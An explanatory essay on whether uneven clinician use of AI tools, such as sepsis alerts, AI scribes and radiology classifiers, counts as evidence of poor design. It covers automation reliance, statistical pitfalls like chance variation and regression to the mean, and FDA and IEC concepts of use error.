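# Should Inconsistent Use of an AI Tool Count as Evidence Against Its Design?

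## What is inconsistent use, and what could it be evidence of?

Inconsistent (or divergent) use of an AI tool means that people differ in whether, when, for what and how they use the same tool on comparable tasks. Psychologists and engineers have studied such differences for decades, first in cockpits, ships and factories and more recently in hospitals and offices. The differences matter in practice because they seem to reflect the quality of the product. If half the visitors push a door and the other half pull it, most people would blame the door. An AI tool is harder to judge because its users also differ in what they know, what their employers ask of them and what their cases require.

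Suppose a hospital buys an alert for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. The software reads each patient's chart and, when a risk score crosses a threshold, shows a pop-up recommending antibiotics. A junior doctor orders them every time. After a month of alerts for patients who had no infection, a senior colleague on the same ward closes the pop-up without reading it. A night nurse has noticed that the list of scores tends to put the sickest patients at the top and plans rounds by it, a use neither the maker nor the hospital intended. The hospital's safety committee must decide whether to complain to the maker, train the staff, change the ward's routine or do nothing.

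### Four kinds of difference

Some people use a tool and others don't use it at all. On January 15, 2025, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville gave more than 2,400 clinicians an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, report that 1,223 clinicians had used it by the end of March, and that about a fifth of visit notes drew on it. The same person may also use a tool for only some of a day's work. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, followed a scribe in 14 emergency departments of one American health system, where 166 of 329 clinicians used it. None of them used it for every note, and the median user used it for 16.2% of notes. Part of this was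 probably a matter of time, since a year after the rollout, 77% of the clinicians who were still active users used the scribe for more than 40% of their notes.

People may also use a tool for different tasks. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the clinicians who care for inpatients at one large hospital that had not endorsed any AI tool. Of the 54 who answered, 36 used AI in their clinical work. Thirty-two of them asked it miscellaneous clinical questions and only 16 had it write material for patients, although OpenEvidence, the medical tool that 28 of the 36 used, can write patient handouts.

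People also differ in how they use a tool. In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) looked at how physicians entered written cases into GPT-4, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones. Some pasted in the whole case, some pasted selected parts, some summarized it in their own words, and others typed short queries as if into a search engine. A few trimmed the case because they assumed the full text would overwhelm the chatbot, and one wrote summaries so as not to feel that the machine was doing all the thinking. The researchers then sorted 253 completed cases from two randomized trials by these styles and found that no style was associated with higher scores.

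The difference in use that matters most for safety is how far people rely on the output. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to recommend a brand and write a memo to a chief executive. All had the same tool, task and instructions. About 60% worked in a constant back-and-forth with the model, 27% handed over the whole job and accepted the result with few or no edits, and 14% gave it selected pieces of work while keeping control of the analysis. The last group named the right brand most often. Some of the back-and-forth users asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then accepted its confident defense of a wrong answer, so close engagement did not guarantee a correct recommendation.

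A usage log can hide these differences. Candelon and colleagues point out that a consultant who accepts a draft at once may look identical in the data to one who accepts it after an hour of argument. On the invented ward, a count of opened and closed boxes would distinguish the junior doctor from the senior one but miss the nurse.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Researchers still describe these patterns with terms from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people work with automation. "Use" meant an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" meant relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor the machine poorly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" meant neglecting automation, commonly because of false alarms.

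Disuse arises when most alarms are false, as they can be when a condition is rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and an alert fires for nine of them and for one in ten of the other patients. It fires 108 times, and 99 of those alarms are false. A doctor who dismisses every alert is therefore right eleven times out of twelve, but dismisses the alerts for nine patients who have sepsis. Parasuraman and Riley complained that people who set an alert's threshold often forget how rare the condition is.

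Their remaining category, "abuse", shifts attention away from the operator. They used it for designers who automate a function, and managers who install the automation, without due regard for what it does to human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever the machine leaves over. Abuse in this sense can itself bring about misuse and disuse. If the maker of the sepsis alert set the threshold carelessly, or the hospital switched it on for wards where sepsis is rare, the senior doctor's habit is a symptom, however bad it looks on an audit. (Safety engineers make a related move when they speak of "use error", a term that does not blame the user.)

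In later work, over-reliance and under-reliance have largely replaced misuse and disuse. Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI programs that review software for security flaws, draws on an older division of over-reliance errors into errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. The junior doctor could make the first kind of error by giving antibiotics to a patient who has no infection, and the second by no longer looking for sepsis in patients whose charts trigger no alert.

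Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, and warn against inferring one directly from the other. Operators may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See also give examples of too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. For both problems, Lee and See recommend calibrating trust so that it rises and falls with what the automation can do.

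AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, observes that hospitals count on clinicians to review AI output effectively and consistently, and that clinicians do not always do so. Effectiveness and consistency are separate demands. Suppose a tool gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right. If every doctor accepts all 100, their use is perfectly consistent, but they all make the same ten mistakes. Two doctors can also have the same acceptance rate and different results. If each accepts 90 recommendations, one might reject the ten wrong ones and make no mistakes, while the other rejects ten right ones, accepts the ten wrong ones, and makes twenty. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of people's skill with AI, holds that a tester must measure both how well people catch AI errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

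### Where a fault could lie

Design, training and deployment all shape how people use a tool. The maker decides on the design, which includes the model's behavior, the interface, the default settings, the alerts and the instructions supplied with the tool. The maker or the employer provides training, meaning whatever users learn about the tool before and while they use it. The organization that deploys the tool decides who gets it, at which step of the job, and with what staffing, rules, monitoring and incentives. A fault in any of these can lead people to use the tool differently. Use can also differ when nothing is wrong, because the patients differ or because two sound methods give the same result.

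Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. Wright and colleagues investigated why so many clinicians at Vanderbilt used the scribe little or not at all. Some found that the drafts contained errors, ran too long or took more time to edit than their old way of writing notes, all of which look like design faults. Others did not know the tool existed, although the hospital had advertised it on posters and screensavers. Several felt that their existing routine already worked well. Clinicians with Android phones could not start the scribe because it ran only on Apple devices at the time. This resulted from both the maker's choice of which devices to support and the hospital's choice to launch without equipping everyone. The researchers attributed the partial uptake to the technology's limits combined with their own rollout.

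Research on over-reliance also suggests causes both inside and outside a tool's design. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, the size of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions. The interface is part of the design, while accountability mostly depends on deployment. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) groups the causes of over-reliance on large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, into the model, the system around it and the user. It also mentions employers, since an organization that treats AI as authoritative gives its staff a reason not to check its output.

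### What a difference in use is evidence of

An observation supports a hypothesis to the degree that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. So when users behave as if confused, the strength of the evidence for a bad design depends as much on how often good designs lead to that behavior as on how often bad designs do. People often overlook this and reason that bad designs confuse users, that these users behave as if confused, and that the design must therefore be bad.

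Probability theory turns this into a rule of multiplication. One starts with the odds that a design is bad before looking at how people use it, and multiplies them by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of divergence if the design is bad ÷ chance of divergence if the design is good)

The denominator of that fraction matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 200 tools, 100 with bad designs and 100 with good ones, and users diverge on 90 of the bad ones. If they also diverge on 60 of the good ones, then 150 tools show divergence and 90 of those are bad. Seeing divergence therefore raises the committee's probability of a bad design only slightly, from 50% to 60%. If users diverge on only 10 of the good ones, then 100 tools show divergence and 90 of those are bad, so the same behavior on the ward raises the probability to 90%.

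The starting odds matter too. If only one tool in ten is badly designed to begin with, the same ratios of 1.5 and 9 raise the probability of a bad design to about 14% and 50%.

The committee cannot know the true figures, but it can ask which differences in use a good tool would also produce. Half of Vanderbilt's clinicians did not use the scribe, but even an excellent scribe would have gone unused by people who had never heard of it or owned the wrong phone, so half-use alone is only weak evidence against the design. The complaint that editing a draft took longer than writing the note by hand deserves more weight, because a better scribe would provoke it less often. Kashiouris and colleagues tested one innocent explanation for the patchy use in their emergency departments, the complexity of the cases, and found that it did not account for the pattern. They concede that their data cannot test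 others, such as conversations too broken up to record, the bother of logging in and trust that grows slowly.

The ratio can even drop below one. A chatbot that accepts either a pasted case or a five-word question encourages several styles of work, while a rigid form would impose one on everyone. If the maker wanted physicians to work in their own way, the four styles that Siden and colleagues found would be a sign of success.

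Evidence of a fault can fall well short of proof. Even if there is a 90% chance that the design is at fault, the committee would be wrong to blame it one time in ten. That may be enough reason to call the maker but not to remove the alert. Legal liability depends on more than whether a product is probably bad. In American product law, an injured person must generally show that a particular defect, such as a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, caused the injury. When the senior doctor closes the alert boxes, nobody is harmed until a patient with sepsis goes untreated, and until then the maker owes no damages, however bad the alert is. A maker may also be liable for a missing warning on a tool that otherwise works as it should.

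Each of the committee's options has serious defenders. Those who would fix the design, as Lee and See's work on displays and trust suggests, argue that people can judge how much to rely on a tool only from what it shows them of its abilities, and that one change by the maker reaches every user. Those who would train the users can point to physicians in Siden and colleagues' interviews who learned only by chance that they could paste a whole case into a chatbot, which someone could have told them without any redesign.

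Candelon and colleagues think it is mainly the employer who should specify which style of work suits which task and watch for people who gradually start handing everything over to the AI, since an order to keep "humans in the loop" does neither. The case for leaving professional judgment alone is that experienced physicians already differ in how much information they need to solve the same case, so a uniform way of using the tool might suit some of them worse and help no patient. Vanderbilt's managers took a similar view of their scribe. They had never aimed for everyone to use it, and offered it to clinicians as an optional resource.

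## How much of the inconsistency is real, and how can its cause be found?

The safety committee should find out how uneven use is before it asks who is at fault. If a hospital ranks its clinicians by how often they follow an alert, the top and bottom of the list will be far apart, and some of that gap would exist even if everyone treated the alert the same way. Each clinician sees a limited number of alerts, their patients differ, and a person with an extreme score one month usually has a less extreme one the next. Statisticians who compare hospitals have long had to separate these effects from real differences in practice, and their methods also work for AI tools.

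### Small samples

Suppose four hospitals buy the sepsis alert, and ten clinicians in each see 50 comparable alerts. On average the forty clinicians follow 60% of them. If all forty had exactly the same inclination, a 60% chance of following any given alert, their scores would still differ, just as forty people who each toss a coin 50 times get different numbers of heads. The variance that chance adds to such a score is

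p × (1 − p) ÷ n

where p is the true rate and n is the number of alerts. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50, or 0.0048. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 7 percentage points. Among forty identical clinicians, the lowest scorer would typically follow about 45% of alerts and the highest about 75%.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a variance of 0.04. Variances from independent sources add (standard deviations do not), so the auditor subtracts the 0.0048 due to chance and gets about 0.035. That is a standard deviation of about 19 points, so in this example nearly all of the spread is real. With only ten alerts per clinician, chance alone would have produced a spread of about 15 points.

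In *Separating variability in healthcare practice patterns from random error*, Thomas and Schulte (2018) simulated 225 hospitals with realistic numbers of patients and true treatment rates from 20% to 33%. The raw rates overstated the variation nearly threefold. But when they corrected for random error in real records of how many heart-attack patients saw a physician within a week, where hospitals' raw rates ran from 2.6% to 51.6%, most of the variation remained. The correction had more effect in German data on sepsis care, where it greatly reduced the differences between hospitals in patient outcomes (*Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*). Some of that reduction may be an artifact, because the method pulls each hospital's figure toward the average, and Thomas and Schulte warn that the resulting figures are too close together.

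Users of AI tools often see few alerts, so much of the apparent difference between them can be chance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American health system before and after it adopted an AI tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. In the first year with the tool, radiologists rejected about 30% of its flags, and the most skeptical 5% of them rejected at least about 65%. But the median radiologist read only 5.4 such scans a month, and the AI flagged about 11% of scans, which makes roughly seven flags a year. If every radiologist saw seven flags and had the same 30% chance of rejecting each one, the most skeptical 5% would still reject at least four of the seven, or 57%. A yearly ranking of individual radiologists is therefore weak evidence of real differences between them. Some real differences probably remain,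 since men rejected 18.0% of flags on average and women 11.6%, and averages over dozens of people depend less on luck.

### Different patients

Even with thousands of alerts, two groups of clinicians may accept them at different rates only because they treat different patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert that warns prescribers when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of painkillers such as ibuprofen. The alert fired 2,361 times from 2020 to 2024. Emergency clinicians accepted 96% of their alerts, while family and internal medicine clinicians accepted 48%.

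The gap between the two departments may partly reflect differences in their patients. In the same data, clinicians accepted only 40% of alerts when the patient had a record of using such a painkiller before, and 96% of the rest. Perhaps they reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could go on taking it. If 86% of the family doctors' alerts concerned earlier users and almost none of the emergency department's did, the two departments would show this same gap even if their doctors treated the same kind of patient identically. The departments' patients may differ less than that, but a manager needs to know the actual mix before deciding that the family doctors need training.

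The severity of patients' illness can have a similar effect. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in an academic emergency department overrode 57.1% of medication alerts for the most severely ill patients and 63.5% for the least ill. A doctor who mostly treated minor cases would therefore look slightly more dismissive of alerts than a colleague with the same habits who treated sicker patients.

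An auditor can compare clinicians on the same type of patient, or look for settings that assign patients to clinicians at random. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists in the health system they studied.

### Extreme scores drift back

An extreme score usually combines an unusual habit with unusual luck. The luck is unlikely to repeat, so a second score tends to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Francis Galton described it in the nineteenth century when he noticed that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves, and short parents have taller ones.

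*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) gives an example using health plan members with chronic heart or lung disease. The most expensive fifth of each group cost an average of about $20,000 to $27,000 in one year and $7,000 to $10,000 in the next, although nobody had tried to reduce their costs. The costs of the least expensive fifth rose from less than $300 each to between $4,700 and $8,000. A company selling a program for expensive patients could have taken credit for the drop in the first group's costs.

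For scores that follow a bell curve, Linden gives the expected drift as

C × σ × (1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, ρ is the correlation between the first and second measurement, and C depends on how extreme the selected group is. For the bottom quarter, C is about 1.27. Suppose the auditor picks the ten clinicians who follow the fewest sepsis alerts and measures them again later. With 50 alerts each, ρ is about 0.88 if their real habits stay the same, and the group's average rises by about 3 points. With ten alerts each, ρ falls to about 0.6 and the average rises from 29% to 42%. Any training course that took place between the two measurements would appear to have worked, and so would a redesigned pop-up.

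Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, penalizes hospitals where too many patients return soon after discharge. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* estimates that regression to the mean could explain 35% to 48% of the improvement in penalized hospitals between 2016 and 2019, depending on the illness. Linden prefers to assign people to the intervention at random, since both groups then regress toward the mean equally. When that isn't possible, an organization can average several earlier measurements before it decides who counts as extreme.

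### Person or place?

The auditor of the four hospitals can now ask how much of the real variance of 0.035 lies between hospitals and how much between colleagues in the same hospital. Suppose the hospitals' average scores are 41%, 55%, 67% and 77%, which have a variance of about 0.024. About 0.002 of that arises because each average comes from only ten people, who would differ somewhat in any hospital. That leaves about 0.022, roughly three fifths of 0.035, for real differences between hospitals. The other two fifths lie between colleagues.

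The three fifths would be a reason for the committee to look at what a hospital's staff share, such as its staffing, rules, local training and patients. But the figure is imprecise because it comes from only four hospitals. A conventional 95% interval runs from about 30% to more than 90%.

Doctors who change jobs allow a different test, because the same person can be observed in two workplaces. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, studied cardiologists who moved between American regions with different treatment habits. In the first year after the move, their practice shifted by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for every percentage point of difference between the regions, with no further change after that. Molitor infers that the environment explains 60% to 80% of the regional differences. *Providers, Peers and Patients* reports that Swedish cardiologists who moved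 to another hospital also quickly adapted their choice of stent, the small tube that holds an artery open. Neither study involved AI, and neither shows how much depends on management, because a new hospital brings new equipment as well as new colleagues.

A breakdown like this also misses any flaw that misleads all users equally, because it measures only differences. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. If all ten had dropped to 39%, an audit that compared them with one another would have found perfect consistency. The researchers found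 the problem by comparing the readers' aided results with their unaided ones.

The alert's design could help explain why the four hospitals differ, even though they all have the same alert. A design may suit some hospitals and not others, as Vanderbilt's scribe did not suit clinicians with Android phones. The variance between sites would then include an effect of the design, and the maker could still be partly responsible for it.

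### One tool, one training program, 140 radiologists

The main study of how the same AI affects different clinicians is Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. In its experiment, radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without help from an image classifier that performed about as well as board-certified radiologists. The classifier showed a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, without explanations or marks on the image.

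Yu and colleagues analyzed 140 of the radiologists. Of these, 107 read 60 cases each, half with the AI and half without, and never saw the same case twice. The other 33 read their 60 cases four times, once for each combination of having or not having the AI and the patient's history, with two weeks between sessions. All received the same onboarding, which included information about the AI's performance, a video of the interface, comprehension questions and practice cases with sample predictions.

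Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability for a finding and the average probability given by five experienced chest specialists. They calculated the AI's effect on each radiologist as the error without it minus the error with it. Across the 140 radiologists, this effect ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points on the 100-point scale, so the AI made some of them worse and others better. These effects are small partly because they are averaged over many findings that were plainly absent. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from −8.914 to 5.563. The researchers pulled individual estimates toward the average to allow for luck, so chance is unlikely to account for the whole range.

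The researchers then tried to predict which radiologists would gain. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict this, either separately or together. When a statistical model used all three to divide the radiologists into likely and less likely gainers, the likely gainers improved by 0.070 points and the others by 0.091, a negligible difference and the opposite of what the model predicted. There were differences to predict, because dividing the radiologists by their actual results gave one half that gained 0.472 points on average and another that lost 0.357.

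Unaided skill did not predict the gain either, although it seemed to in a simple analysis, where each extra point of unaided error went with about a third of a point more benefit from the AI. That fits the common belief that help does most for the weakest, but Yu and colleagues showed that it was regression to the mean again. Suppose two radiologists have a true error of 10 points, both with and without the AI. One has a bad run on the unaided cases and scores 12, the other has a good run and scores 8, and both score 10 with the AI. The first seems to be a weak reader who gained 2 points and the second a strong reader who lost 2, although the AI did nothing for either. Because the unaided score is used both to measure skill and to calculate the gain, a bad run on the unaided cases makes a reader look both weaker and more helped by the AI.

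The researchers addressed this with split sampling. They measured the gain on one case and the radiologist's unaided skill on all the other unaided cases, then repeated this for every case, so that a bad reading of one case could not distort both numbers at once. The relationship between skill and gain shrank until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Any hospital that compares its staff before and after introducing a tool risks the same false finding, and may conclude that its weakest clinicians are the ones who need the tool.

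The AI's error did predict the effect. When its probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, the radiologists' error fell by 0.679 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.845 points, although this group had only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in the accurate group. Radiologists also did better when the AI's probability was too low than when it was too high by the same amount. Yu and colleagues caution that they showed radiologists the AI's real predictions, so they could not separate the effect of a bad prediction from that of the patient's case. An image that the AI misreads may also be hard for people.

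These radiologists had the same tool and the same training, and they worked in an experiment, so the differences in benefit come mainly from the people and the cases. The design may still contribute, because it includes the accuracy of the predictions. The result also doesn't show that training is useless, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

### Later analyses of the same readings

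The experiment's data are public as Collab-CXR, and other researchers have tested its conclusions. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used data from all 227 radiologists in the three main versions of the experiment and counted how often their yes-or-no diagnoses agreed with the specialists. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists with lower unaided accuracy gained slightly more, but this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

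Martin then added a second trait, calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their actual accuracy. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.685 percentage points more from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.493 points more. Both results were statistically significant. They suggest that knowing one's own limits helps in deciding when to take advice. If so, training might change this difference between people.

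The evidence for this is still thin. Calibration alone was unrelated to the gain, and neither trait was significant when Martin repeated the analysis on a list of 140 radiologists supplied to reproduce the earlier study. Martin also stresses that these associations do not show what improving a radiologist's calibration would do. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, which pools many experiments, reports a similarly unstable result. Seniority was unrelated to how well doctors performed with AI until the analysis accounted for the type of scan, and then senior doctors did better.

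It is hard to tell how much of the inconsistency is real, partly because most radiologists in Collab-CXR never read the same case with and without the AI. In the largest version of the experiment, each of the 159 participants saw a patient at most once. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) treats this as an advantage because it resembles a single real decision. But it also means that a person's apparent gain from the AI partly reflects which cases they read with it and which without. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) notes that a different combination of radiologists read each image, and that the AI's guidance helped in some cases and not in others.

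The choice of outcome also matters. In *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, Patel found that radiologists with significant previous AI experience had about half the odds of recommending treatment or follow-up. Yu and colleagues had found that such experience did not predict who gained accuracy, but the two findings are compatible because Patel did not judge whether the recommendations were right. Reading time is also a doubtful measure of how carefully clinicians read. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reports that clinicians in Collab-CXR took longer on average with the AI than without it, and explains that the recorded time includes work with the interface.

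In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of average benefit from AI predictions to radiologists giving them too little weight.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out whether design, training or deployment causes a difference in use, an investigator has to change one and hold the other two fixed. To test the design in the four hospitals, the investigator would give a new version of the alert to a random half of the clinicians in each, without extra teaching or changes to their shifts. To test training, the investigator would send a random half on a course and leave the alert and the shifts alone. Deployment is harder to test, because a ward cannot easily follow two staffing rules at once. The investigator would have to randomize whole wards or hospitals, for example by sending the alert to a nurse in some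 of them, and would need far more than four.

Since people can be consistently wrong, each test should count errors as well as divergence. A pop-up that doctors cannot close without ordering antibiotics would remove almost all the divergence, but it would also make doctors treat many patients for an infection they don't have.

Ordinary rollouts rarely meet these conditions. In the health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, developed automation bias, or responded to institutional pressure to avoid missed diagnoses. Over the same years, the vendor also improved the interface, new sites joined, and the group of radiologists changed. Any of these could have caused the drop, and the data published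 so far do not separate their effects.

Even a well-run test may find more than one cause. Suppose the sepsis alert appears only on desktop computers, and doctors in the lowest-scoring hospital carry tablets on their rounds. They see many alerts too late to act on them. The maker then releases a version that also runs on tablets, with these invented results:

| Share of alerts followed | Desktop-only alert | Alert on desktops and tablets |
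|---|---|---|
| Hospital where doctors use tablets | 41% | 75% |
| Hospital where doctors use desktops | 77% | 78% |

With the new alert, the gap between the hospitals shrinks from 36 points to 3, so the design was a cause of the gap, even though both hospitals had the same design. But the gap might also have closed if the first hospital had kept the old alert and put desktop computers at the bedside, and a test of deployment would then have found a cause there too. Both findings would be correct, so the committee would have to choose between the repairs on other grounds, such as their cost, how many other hospitals each would help, and whether the maker could have known that doctors carried tablets.

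## How do safety engineers interpret divergent use?

Safety engineers routinely ask whether the maker could have known that doctors carried tablets, and they try to answer this before a product goes on sale. In medicine, they watch people use a device, record each mistake and ask what about the device led to it. They don't need to know how much users differ, because one nurse pressing the wrong button can be reason enough to move the button, even if everyone else presses the right one.

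### From "user error" to "use error"

"User error" was the usual label for a misread display, a lapse of attention or a step that nobody had taught the user. Blaming the user left little to investigate. According to Today's Medical Developments, a trade magazine, the term "use error" first appeared in a device-industry periodical in 1995 and reversed the presumption that the user was at fault. People will misread displays and lose focus, so a maker has to plan for these errors as it does for flat batteries.

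The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, bases its advice to manufacturers on the newer term, "use error." The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a use error as an act, or a failure to act, that the maker did not expect. Its result must also differ from what the user expected, have some cause other than device failure, and have harmed someone or been capable of doing so. The international standard IEC 62366-1 has a looser definition, quoted in Strigini and Gadala's *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems* (2020). The result need only differ from what the maker intended or the user expected, even if it could not cause harm.

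On the invented ward, the junior doctor who orders antibiotics after every alert makes a use error whenever the patient has no infection. The maker expected a doctor to examine the patient first, and the doctor expected to treat sepsis, but the patient gets an unnecessary drug. The night nurse plans rounds by the list of scores, which the maker never intended, but this is not a use error in the FDA's sense as long as the rounds go as the nurse expected. A Vanderbilt clinician who never opens the scribe and keeps writing notes by hand makes no use error either. Much of the divergence that worries managers therefore doesn't concern a safety engineer.

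A maker that accepts the term takes on a lot of work. The FDA recommends that makers look for use errors during development, change the device where that would help, and then test the final version. The test should find no error that could cause serious harm and that a better interface could prevent. The FDA does not accept a promise to fix a known flaw in the next version. The guidance is not legally binding, and a maker may use another method that satisfies the law.

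Some people in the industry state the principle more strongly than the standard does. Today's Medical Developments quotes the international standard as if every use error were "the direct result of poor user interface design". In Strigini and Gadala's fuller quotation, the sentence begins with "much more commonly", which allows for other causes.

### Abnormal use

Safety engineers do not hold the maker responsible for every way a device is used. In 2016 the FDA made an exception for "abnormal use", meaning deliberate conduct that is reckless, breaks the rules or amounts to sabotage, and that no reasonable interface design could control. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020), which publishes the international standard, defines abnormal use more broadly, as knowingly departing from normal use, by acting or failing to act, when the maker has no reasonable way left to control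 the risk through the interface. Normal use means following the instructions or, for a device without any, accepted practice. The IEC's examples of abnormal use include recklessness, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information, and the last fairly describes a doctor who closes a warning unread.

An article published by Medtec China complained that the FDA's and the IEC's definitions of abnormal use confused manufacturers, because the FDA's covered only abuse while the IEC's included every intentional violation. The FDA revised its guidance on August 3, 2026, and its definition now closely follows the IEC's, according to the consultancy Research Collective, which regards the revision as an update of terminology. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) likewise reports no change in what the agency expects of manufacturers. That may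 be true in practice, but the written definition no longer singles out reckless behavior or sabotage, so more now depends on whether the manufacturer could reasonably have controlled the act.

The classification matters because the IEC's process covers only normal use, including the use errors that occur in it. The process can be used to identify the risks of abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce them. ISO 14971, a separate standard on risk management, fills part of the gap by requiring makers to consider any misuse, intentional or not, that results from readily predictable human behavior. The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, gives the example of a patient who shares a blood-sampling lancet with relatives although the instructions forbid it. In the institute's view, misuse that has happened even once counts as reasonably foreseeable.

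### Is training part of the design?

The FDA's 2016 definition of a device's user interface includes training, along with the screens, buttons, alarms, packaging, labels and instructions. The revised version still lists training materials. Under either version, a confusing slide deck from the maker of the sepsis alert would be part of the alert's interface.

The international standard complicates this by recognizing a "responsible organization", such as a hospital, which answers for the use of the device. The IEC notes that "use" here includes education and training, so responsibility for a doctor's misunderstanding may depend on who taught the doctor. Suppose the maker designs a two-hour course and the hospital cuts it to twenty minutes. The missing material was part of the maker's interface, but the hospital dropped it as part of its deployment. If a survey found the staff "poorly trained",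 the committee could not tell from that finding whether to approach the maker or the hospital.

Training counts as part of the interface, but the FDA ranks it last among the remedies, below a better screen.

### Critical tasks and the order of controls

The engineers start by listing everything a user has to do. For a home blood-sugar meter, the FDA lists seven tasks, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the reading. For each task, they ask what mistakes people could make, what would cause them and what harm could follow. A task is "critical" if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm, where harm includes compromised medical care. Likelihood plays little part because the FDA considers the probability of use errors very hard to determine. Engineers find many of these errors only by watching people use the device.

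The analysts can work up from each action to its possible consequences, or down from a harm to the actions that might cause it. With the sepsis alert, a doctor has to notice the pop-up, see which patient it concerns, judge whether that patient is infected, and order treatment or decline to. These tasks are all critical, and so is continuing to look for sepsis in patients whose charts trigger no alert. Analysts could easily leave that last task off the list because the software shows nothing. The FDA's revised guidance defines a task as one or more interactions with the device, according to Research Collective, and a doctor who examines a patient without an alert is not obviously interacting with the device.

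Once the critical tasks are known, the maker applies controls in a fixed order of preference, which the FDA takes from ISO 14971:

1. Make the device safe by design, for example with connectors that fit only the right part, clearer displays, or the removal of a feature that people select by mistake.
2. Add protective measures, such as guards, interlocks, alerts and screens that ask for essential information before the user can go on.
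3. Provide information, meaning warnings, instructions and training.

The FDA ranks information, such as labels and training, last because labels may not be at hand when someone needs them and people forget what they learned. A maker may combine the levels. When a redesign can't remove an error completely, the FDA still wants the instructions and training to cover it.

One of the FDA's hypothetical cases closely resembles the senior doctor's. A user ignores a device's overheating warning because earlier warnings were false. Although the user understood the warning and chose to disregard it, the FDA's first proposed remedy is to change the device so that it gives fewer false alarms. The FDA then proposes a stronger caution in the manual and a mention in the training.

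Strigini and Gadala agree that design matters but object to the way the international standards present it. A standard on alarms tells designers to minimize both false alarms and missed dangers, as if reducing one did not tend to increase the other. Suppose the sepsis alert fires for nine of ten infected patients and, as before, for 99 patients without sepsis. If doctors act on half of the alerts, about 4.5 infected patients get prompt treatment. If the maker raises the threshold so that the alert catches only eight of the ten but produces 50 false alarms, and doctors find it more credible and act on three quarters of the alerts, six get prompt treatment. The less sensitive alert does more good, provided that doctors respond to the lower rate of false alarms. A louder pop-up might look like the obvious design fix, but it could make doctors more inclined to ignore the alert.

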